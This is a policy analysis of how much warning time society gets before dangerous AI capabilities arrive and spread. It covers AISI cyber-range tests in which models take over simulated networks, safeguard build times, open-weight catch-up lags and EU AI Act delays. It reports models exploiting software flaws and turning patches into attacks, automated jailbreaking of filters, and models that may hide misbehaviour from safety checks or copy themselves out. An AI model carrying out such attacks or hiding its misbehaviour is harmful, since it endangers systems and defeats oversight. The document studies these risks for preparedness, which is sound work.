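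AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete takeover, in April, of The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also warned that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that their results wouldn't separate the best models.

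About a month later, in May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's only other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the jump was large enough to put reliable forecasting in doubt.

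AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, follows many recommended practices for defending a network and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At AISI's February doubling time, the models' cyber time horizon would more than double in those five months.

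AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November. The model broke in on all twelve runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, but more slowly and at about two and a half times the cost. The still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

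AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public could not expect the same performance. The range still had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company with a security team watching its network would be harder to attack, though nobody has measured by how much.

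Defenders got at most seven months of warning, from the April report to the November test. The actual time was presumably shorter, because GPT-6 Astra could have done the same before AISI tested it. Calling the April report a forecast is also generous, because AISI said that future models would be more capable and urged organisations to invest in their defences, but gave no date for attacks on hardened networks. Judging by de Zoete's reaction, AISI itself expected them much later. The warning time was zero or negative if measured from a credible forecast with roughly the right date.

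Zero Energy also gave no intermediate signal. Results went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to a perfect record with GPT-6 Astra, whereas on The Last Ones AISI could watch the average number of completed steps rise from one model to the next. A perfect record gives only a minimum estimate of a model's capability, so AISI again needs a harder range.

### Forecasting an ability during training

Tests like these are run on finished models. Another approach is to look inside a model during training for signs that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this in July with very small language models.

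Howe studied induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has appeared before and continue it the same way. Models usually acquire this ability quite suddenly, but they first develop a simpler component that keeps track of the previous word or symbol. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting points and recorded when the simpler component and induction each appeared. The simpler component appeared a median of 975 training steps before induction, about 15 percent of the run, and its timing predicted almost perfectly which models would acquire induction first. The models' overall error rates gave the same ranking, but only 50 steps ahead.

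Howe fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new models, and the ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 cases. To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could never learn induction. The rule gave no false alarms at first, but it gave one on all ten such models in an artificial language where tracking the previous symbol was useful for other reasons. Combining the internal sign with an early change in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms.

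This method would be harder to apply to large models. Researchers knew which component comes before induction, but nobody knows of such a precursor for most dangerous abilities. Howe could also train dozens of models to calibrate the rule, including ones designed to fail, whereas an AI company usually trains its largest model once. The company would have to recalibrate the method whenever it changed its training in a way that altered the timing. Even if the method worked, a 15 percent lead would give only about two weeks' warning of an ability that appears on day 100 of training. That is long enough to stop the training run, but not to build a safeguard that takes months.

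### The "no fire alarm" argument

A warning also has to persuade people, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that any would. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* opens with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley put students in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. Only one in ten did so when two other people in the room, secretly working for the researchers, ignored it.

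Yudkowsky argued that people in an uncertain situation look to others before reacting because they don't want to seem foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, even for those who had already noticed the smoke. He thought nothing would do the same for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). There would be many warning signs, but after each one respectable people could still say that the danger was decades away. Waiting for a sign that everyone accepts would therefore mean waiting until it was too late.

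In 2026, some organisations took costly or conspicuous steps in response to warning signs without waiting for general agreement. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI began building harder tests. After the December results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

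Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. In December, Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the pace of progress had caught AISI off guard, even though AISI had issued the April warning. By then, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability and released it with safeguards.

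Yudkowsky seems right that people will dispute every signal. If he also meant that nobody acts on a disputed signal, he seems wrong, because a company or a security agency can respond without convincing everyone else. His argument remains strong for laws and agreements to pause, which need much broader support. It is also hard to refute, because he was writing about general intelligence, and a defender could always say that an alarm about hacking was not the kind he meant.

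### The cost of false alarms

Some of the doubt is reasonable, because many loud predictions about AI have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by mid-August and counted only one as correct. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025. The site picks the loudest predictions, so its record is weak evidence about careful forecasters. Some of the failed predictions were wrong mainly about timing. By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code.

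A year's error of that kind makes little difference to someone preparing a law, but it can still damage trust. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) worries that policymakers may take a temporary stall in progress as proof that earlier warnings were wrong, and then distrust both the proposed rules and the people who proposed them. Leicht calls this a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect.

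During a plateau, computing power would keep getting cheaper and more businesses would come to depend on AI. Progress could then resume abruptly and be unusually fast, just when officials were least inclined to listen to warnings. Capabilities haven't plateaued since Leicht wrote in August 2024, so nobody has seen how governments would react to one.

A rough calculation shows how much the loss of trust from a false alarm could matter. Suppose that preparing for a threshold costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $20 million if models cross it. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of a crossing is above 5 percent. Now suppose that a false alarm lowers the chance that officials heed the next warning from 60 percent to 40 percent, and that the next warning is correct. The expected cost of the lost trust is 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million, four times the cost of the unnecessary preparation.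 Including this cost, preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of a crossing is above about 21 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the loss of trust depends partly on how forecasters word their warnings. If models don't cross a threshold by December, a forecaster who said they would is wrong, while one who gave it a 25 percent chance can repeat the warning in January. Leicht therefore advises people who warn about AI to hedge their predictions and openly mention the possibility of a plateau. But officials find it easier to put off acting on a 25 percent chance, so hedging to preserve trust in later warnings may make the current one less effective.

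## How long AI companies need to build safeguards

Even a company that believes a warning immediately needs time to build safeguards, from days to years depending on the safeguard. Engineers can repair a filter against misuse in days or weeks and build a new one in months. Protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments takes years. Nobody has a credible estimate of how long it will take to develop alignment methods, which make a model behave as its developers intend. Most of the evidence with dates comes from Anthropic, which publishes deadlines for its safety goals, and other companies may be faster or slower.

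### Filters against misuse

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They make it harder for people with basic technical training to get the model's help with weapons of mass destruction, and for criminals to steal the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to prepare them after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February. That model didn't need them, but its progress on weapons-related tests suggested that the next one might. Anthropic had the safeguards working less than three months after deciding to prepare them.

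Anthropic could move that fast because many of the parts already existed. It had set out the ASL-3 standard in September 2023, 20 months before activation. It had discussed one of the main security measures, a rule that a second person must approve access to the model's files, in July 2023. It had paid outsiders to attack its filters in 2024, and its researchers published the filtering method in January 2025. A company starting from nothing would probably need more than three months, but less than 20 because Anthropic's engineers had plenty of other work during that time.

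The filters are themselves language models, which read requests and responses and block a narrow range of harmful information. To build them, staff first wrote down which uses to forbid, which to allow, and which were acceptable but close to the dangerous ones. They used this document to generate artificial examples of each kind, trained the filters on the examples, and had testers look for jailbreaks (ways of wording a request that get past the protections). Each step depends on the result of the one before. Repairs are quicker, and Anthropic aims to strengthen the filters within days to weeks of someone discovering a jailbreak.

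Anthropic also saved time by activating ASL-3 before it had established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require it. Anthropic explained at the time that this let it test and refine the protections before it needed them. Nine months later, *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous, so waiting for a clear answer would have added at least nine months to the response time. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

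### What has replaced the ASL-3 approach

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version keeps the ASL-3 protections but drops that commitment for higher levels of capability. Anthropic found that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost, but that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company acting alone. It now publishes nonbinding goals with deadlines, regular risk reports, and recommendations for the whole industry.

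A late safeguard therefore no longer automatically delays a model's release. This makes build times matter more, because delaying a release is one of the few ways to make a negative margin harmless.

The new goals make build times easier to measure. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) and its archive, *Previous goals* (2026).

| Safeguard | Start | Finish | Time | Result |
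|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks on the company's own filters | 19 February 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 7.5 months | Working system |
| Isolated research environment | 2 April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 6 months | Prototype |
| Check that outputs come from the right model | 2 April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 6 months | Prototype running on live traffic |
| Hardening of internal systems against attack | by 5 May 2026 | 1 July 2027 (planned) | at least 14 months | Unfinished |

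These figures probably make safeguards look quicker to build than they are. Anthropic chose goals that it considered ambitious but achievable, so the figures leave out safeguards that would have taken too long for it to promise. It also judged for itself whether it had met the goals, and some of the work may have begun before the start dates. Two of the three finished projects produced only prototypes.

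Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, the hardening work would finish several months after it is needed, even if it stays on schedule.

### Protecting model weights against theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine what it can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's filters. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. It requires a company to store weights on a completely isolated network, severely restrict its hardware suppliers and maintain eight independent layers of security.

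RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the work might take years, but did not say how many. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Clymer and colleagues also say that defending against the strongest attackers would take years, but they cite RAND for this, so it is not an independent estimate.

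*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a standard first released in draft in March 2026, gives a more definite schedule. The task force behind it started work in March 2025 and wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, four or five years after RAND's report. Much of that time goes into buildings and chips. Chipmakers need years to develop new security features, and AI companies have to ask for them before the chip's basic design is settled. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated.

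Companies may be unable to set a timeline for overcoming other obstacles. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for hidden attacks by sophisticated adversaries, and private companies may be unable to vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help.

The task force also wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They would have to prepare the buildings, chips and staff in advance, because a company that waited for a warning before starting would need years.

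Progress since 2024 has been uneven. RAND's experts agreed that confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights even while a model is running, was a strategic next step, feasible in the near term but not yet ready for everyday use. Two years later, in *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked it fourth among the field's most important tasks, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security, although the rankings came from a wider group of experts. In an undated talk, *Security*, one expert guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing Level 2 and moving to Level 3, with a few perhaps starting on Level 4.

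Partial protection can arrive much sooner. ASL-3 included more than 100 new security controls, though Anthropic didn't design them to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target it specifically. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights can take up terabytes, and at one megabyte per second a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives the security team time to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic called this control preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

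### Secure training environments

A secure training environment protects a model while its developers are still working on it. In the SL5 draft, training and research take place on a network with no outside connections. Separate enclaves inside that network hold the weights and run only approved code. AI models carry out research experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves. Many of the barriers that keep spies out would also make it harder for a model to copy itself to an outside computer.

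Anthropic's prototype of an isolated network took six months and was built mainly to find out how much isolation would slow researchers down. The company did little work on the physical security that a full version would need. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had begun using some of the necessary controls day to day and planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future".

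That is progress, but running a finished model in isolation is probably easier than training one there, because researchers constantly bring in new code and data during training. Anthropic has given no date for moving its training into isolation. SL5 would also cap how much data can leave an enclave over the network, which might make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites.

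### Alignment methods

The time needed to apply an existing alignment method is a poor guide to how long it will take to find one that works on much more capable models. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is mostly with applying existing methods. In February it set a goal of systematically checking by October whether its models and their training data fit Claude's Constitution, a published description of how it wants its models to behave. By October it was automatically assessing models against the constitution and using interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, in its safety assessments.

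Other parts went less well. Anthropic did less testing with deliberately misaligned models than it had intended. Its new review of training data found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running the review routinely. It had also warned that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished before release. If that happens, the safeguard will come too late for each new model, no matter how long researchers have had to develop the method.

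A filter project can finish when skilled attackers stop finding serious jailbreaks, but alignment work has no comparable end point. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that models trying to hide their misbehaviour can make it hard to tell whether safety is improving. Planners would do better to treat the build time as unknown than to assume a figure such as two or ten years and calculate a margin from it.

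### Serial and parallel work

More staff can shorten work that divides into independent parts. If a company needs 100 security controls, for example, different teams can install many of them at the same time. But a step that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it, even with extra staff, so the length of a project depends on its longest chain of dependent steps, known as the critical path.

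Suppose a company wants to move its best model into an isolated environment. The durations here are invented.

| Step | Must wait for | Duration | Runs from month |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all systems and data flows | nothing | 2 months | 0 to 2 |
| Design the network | list | 2 months | 2 to 4 |
| Order and receive secure hardware | design | 6 months | 4 to 10 |
| Rewrite research software | design | 5 months | 4 to 9 |
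| Vet staff | list | 4 months | 2 to 6 |
| Install everything | hardware and software | 2 months | 10 to 12 |
| Attack the system and fix weaknesses | installation and vetting | 3 months | 12 to 15 |

The steps add up to 24 months, but the project takes 15 because some of them overlap. The critical path consists of the list (2 months), the design (2), the hardware (6), the installation (2) and the final tests (3).

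If the company doubles its programmers and they rewrite the software in 2.5 months instead of five, the project still takes 15 months, because the installers are waiting for hardware. If it instead orders the hardware on the first day, the hardware arrives in month six, but the software isn't ready until month nine, so the project takes 14 months. Doing both cuts the project to 11.5 months. The extra programmers therefore save 2.5 months, but only if the company also orders the hardware early. Hardware ordered early may not suit the finished design.

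RAND similarly advises companies that need to climb several security levels within a few years to identify the slowest measures from the higher levels and start on them while still completing the lower ones. The SL5 task force followed the same logic and devoted its first draft to measures with long lead times.

Projects that could run in parallel often don't, because the same people have to do them. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of its isolated environment by 15 May 2026. Ten days before that deadline, it postponed the work by four and a half months, to 30 September, so that it could put more resources into hardening its existing systems, although neither project depended on the other's results.

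### Whether AI can speed up the building

AI models can act as extra programmers, and sometimes they can also speed up the steps that determine when a safeguard is finished. The clearest measured case is Anthropic's automated system for attacking the company's own filters. Anthropic compared it with human participants in programmes that paid for successful jailbreaks and ran between April and September 2026. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes had taken weeks to months.

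The whole project speeds up much less than the step that AI takes over. Suppose a filter takes twelve weeks to build, and people spend six of those weeks testing it. If AI cuts the testing to two days, that step is 21 times as fast, but the project still takes a little over six weeks. Anthropic also spent seven and a half months building the system before it could save any time, so a company that starts after a warning may not benefit until its second or third filter.

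Similar gains may be possible in alignment, at least for known problems. Once researchers have identified a failure and found a way to measure it, AI agents can try many ideas on small models and keep those that work.

But methods that work on small models may fail on the largest ones. And if a model has learned to hide its deception, an agent that optimises the measured score might make the deception harder to detect instead of removing it. For this reason, Chan and colleagues expect that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research.

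AI may also help choose which ideas to pursue. In an early experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases they outperformed human experts. But many safety proposals can't be compared on a benchmark, so AI may be less useful for choosing between them. There is also little data on whether AI raises productivity as much on safety teams as on other teams.

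AI can therefore probably save the most time on misuse filters, searches for security weaknesses, software for isolated environments and fixes for failures that researchers can already measure. It could plausibly cut the time needed to build filters from months to weeks. AI would help much less with SL5, because companies have to wait for buildings, chips and staff vetting. It would also help less with alignment failures that nobody can measure yet, because people would still have to choose the research directions and judge the results.

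## How long others have to prepare before a capability spreads

An AI company's safeguards apply only to its own models. If one of its models crosses a capability threshold and the company restricts access, hospitals, banks, software makers and governments have time to prepare until someone releases a comparable model that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

The *catch-up window* is the time between the first model with a capability and the first freely downloadable model with it. If a danger begins only when the capability is freely available, the window adds to the warning time:

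time to prepare = warning time + catch-up window

In the earlier network example, defenders had nine months of warning and needed twelve. If downloadable models take six months to catch up, defenders have 15 months, and the margin rises from −3 months to +3. The extra time only helps against attackers who have to wait for a downloadable model.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to prepare. Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models.

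Toner agrees that such people will attempt catastrophic attacks, but doubts that any policy can keep a given level of AI capability scarce for long. Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, while matching an older model gets cheaper. If uranium worked this way, bomb-makers would need less of it each year, and inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

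Prices since then support Toner's point. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model released five months later. The two did about equally well on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

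Toner would still delay free release for a while, but would use the time to build defences that work no matter who has the capability, such as helping the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. In Toner's version, that work has to be done before the capability spreads, so it matters how long that takes.

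### How far behind downloadable models are

Two recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ by about a factor of two. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) put the best downloadable model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) found a lag of about three months on general benchmarks for another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

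Downloadable models seem to catch up faster on some skills than on others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

The two estimates also depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score, so downloadable models took 64 days to catch up to that level of ability. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, but only because 29 more days had passed. The three-month figure is how old the best downloadable level of ability was in early December, counting from when a closed model reached it.

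The same correction shortens the cybersecurity figure. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The closed model GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and two others passed 160 in April. GLM-5.3 came out in August (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*), so the window was less than five months on these scores, some of which come from only a few tests.

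AISI's estimate of four to seven months falls between the others. On 70 short hacking tasks, the downloadable GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the time to prepare appears to be shrinking. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to maximize the downloadable models' performance.

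Public tests can make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. The difference may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Real networks are more like private tests, which is one reason to lean towards the longer estimates. Another is that most estimates start from a closed model's public release, although its developer had it earlier.

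For cybersecurity, four to seven months seems a reasonable range to plan with. But the window could shrink if AI progress speeds up. If closed models stay ahead by a constant ratio, then

catch-up window = doubling time × log2(ratio)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in time horizons, so the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio is 0.8 of a doubling, at Mozilla's 5.5-month doubling time for closed models. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, the same ratio would be a lag of 2.9 months, and if the doubling time then halved, the lag would be 1.4 months. Faster progress would therefore shorten both the warning time and the lag, unless the leading companies also pulled further ahead.

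### How long defenders need

A newly found software flaw stays dangerous until someone confirms it, the software's maker writes a patch, and the organisations using the software install the patch. Confirming flaws takes skilled people. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws with AI but had manually reviewed only about 6,000.

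Writing a patch is often quick. Anthropic reported in May that it took an average of two weeks for a serious flaw. Installing patches takes longer, and flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to findings from the credit-rating company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

If those three months start when the patch comes out, writing and installing it take about three and a half months. A six-month window would then leave two and a half months to find and confirm the flaw, while a 64-day window would close before most organisations had installed the patch. By convention, software makers get 90 days before the finder of a flaw publishes it. A maker that used all 90 would bring the total to about six months, which would take up the whole of the longer window. Anthropic plans to cut this period to 30 days for serious flaws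 in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human help. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer. The same approach failed on Chrome. Once a model like this can be downloaded, organisations that take three months to install a patch are exposed for most of that time.

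For synthetic DNA, the best available figure for preparation time is 18 months, the planned gap between a government order for new screening rules and the date they would apply. President Biden ordered the rules in October 2023, the White House published them in April 2024, and they were due to apply to federally funded buyers from April 2025. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace them. Nobody seems to have measured how long DNA suppliers take to improve their screening, which could be much less than 18 months.

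The window for biology is also uncertain, but probably far shorter than 18 months. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the potentially dangerous biology tasks that SaferAI gave it.

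### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release and started a programme to let defenders use it first, so that they could prepare before similar capabilities spread. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The named partners included only one bank, JPMorganChase, and no hospitals. Hospitals would benefit mainly by installing patches that others wrote.

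By then, many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, but wrote that defending the world's computer systems "might take years". By its own estimate, the work was likely to continue after those abilities had spread.

Companies fixing their own software moved quickly. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. By October, partners and others in the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). It is unclear how many of these they have fixed.

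Fixes to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, came much more slowly. The table combines Anthropic's May update with figures from EconoTimes and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's public records.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Confirmed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 75 (serious flaws only) |
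| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |
| 30 November | no new figure | 629 |

Anthropic's records probably make what VulnCheck calls a "staggering failure" look worse than it was. Anthropic updates them in occasional large batches, and VulnCheck had itself counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic when the records showed 217 fixes. The jump to 629 fixes in four weeks also suggests that many earlier fixes were missing from the records. Most of the 37,966 possible flaws had not been reported to the software's maintainers, so they had little chance to fix them.

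Even the latest figure, 629 fixes, is only 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws in Anthropic's November tally. At the average rate since April, about 80 a month, fixing the rest would take more than four years. A single patch may take two weeks, but maintainers with hundreds of reports can't start on them all at once, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Many reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

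Other models caught up while this work was going on. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close in the same month Mythos Preview was announced, scoring 162 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index to Mythos Preview's 165. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor and block users.

Sources disagree on whether a downloadable model has matched Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says GLM-5.3 has, which would make the window for preparing less than five months. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview and was still the best downloadable model in late October, so by that measure the window had lasted more than six months and was still open. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind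 in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, an estimate that was too optimistic if Lambert is right.

Restricting Mythos Preview gained defenders some months, although by August they had fixed only a small part of the known open-source flaws. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that downloadable models had already caught up, but this seems to have been premature. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, had just come out, and AISI found it comparable to closed models that predated Mythos Preview. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it the best downloadable model for hacking at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

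The consequences so far have been milder than many people feared. In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for over a month without much visible effect. Later that month, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to talk about "Black October", and Lambert became less sure. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it tracked. That is reassuring about those flaws, but the figure excludes attacks that use flaws Anthropic never found, and a few months is a short time for judging a downloadable model.

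### Dangers the window does not delay

If someone steals a model's weights, the thief gets its capabilities at once, and so does everyone else if the thief publishes them. The window for preparing therefore depends on weight security, which is still years away from stopping theft by the most capable states. Toner also warns that new techniques could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. In that case the window might be close to zero, because attackers would already have the models when the technique was discovered.

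Windows can also overlap. If models cross a new dangerous threshold every three months and each window lasts six months, defenders have to prepare for two dangers at a time, often with the same staff. Chan and colleagues point out that people and institutions may not respond faster as AI progress speeds up. Toner is pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

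The window before a capability spreads gives no protection from a danger that arises inside the first company to have it, such as a model sabotaging that company's research. The only time to prepare for such a danger is the warning time. Toner limits the argument to misuse, and is much less confident that society could adapt to losing control of AI models that are more capable than people.

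## How long it takes to pass and enforce a law

A law can compel an AI company to guard against dangers that arise inside it, but passing and enforcing one usually takes years. The European Union's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. At the present pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would double nearly 11 times in that period. Starting from today's 27 hours, AI models would then be completing tasks that take a skilled person about 25 working years.

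The delay between a warning and an enforceable law has four parts. Someone has to turn the warning into a proposal, a legislature has to pass it, the law has to come into force, and a regulator has to become able to enforce it. The first part is the hardest to measure because lawmakers seldom begin to take a warning seriously on a specific date. Timelines therefore usually start with the bill, so they understate the total delay.

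### The EU AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The Act came into force in August 2024, but most of its duties started later. The first bans applied from February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, applied from August 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission could not fine the makers of those models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

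Other duties have not taken effect yet. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were supposed to apply from August 2026 but now start in December 2027. The start date for rules on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

One reason for the postponement is that companies still lack most of the technical standards that would show them how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver these by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, which is longer than the Act itself took. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and relies on a code of practice instead.

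The postponement passed quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, and the Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it about six months later. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), expected the Act to be difficult to amend, and the quick adoption partly counters that. But relaxing a deadline is easier than adding a duty, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

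The amendment did add bans on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. The EU can therefore ban a narrow practice within about a year, at least if almost nobody defends it.

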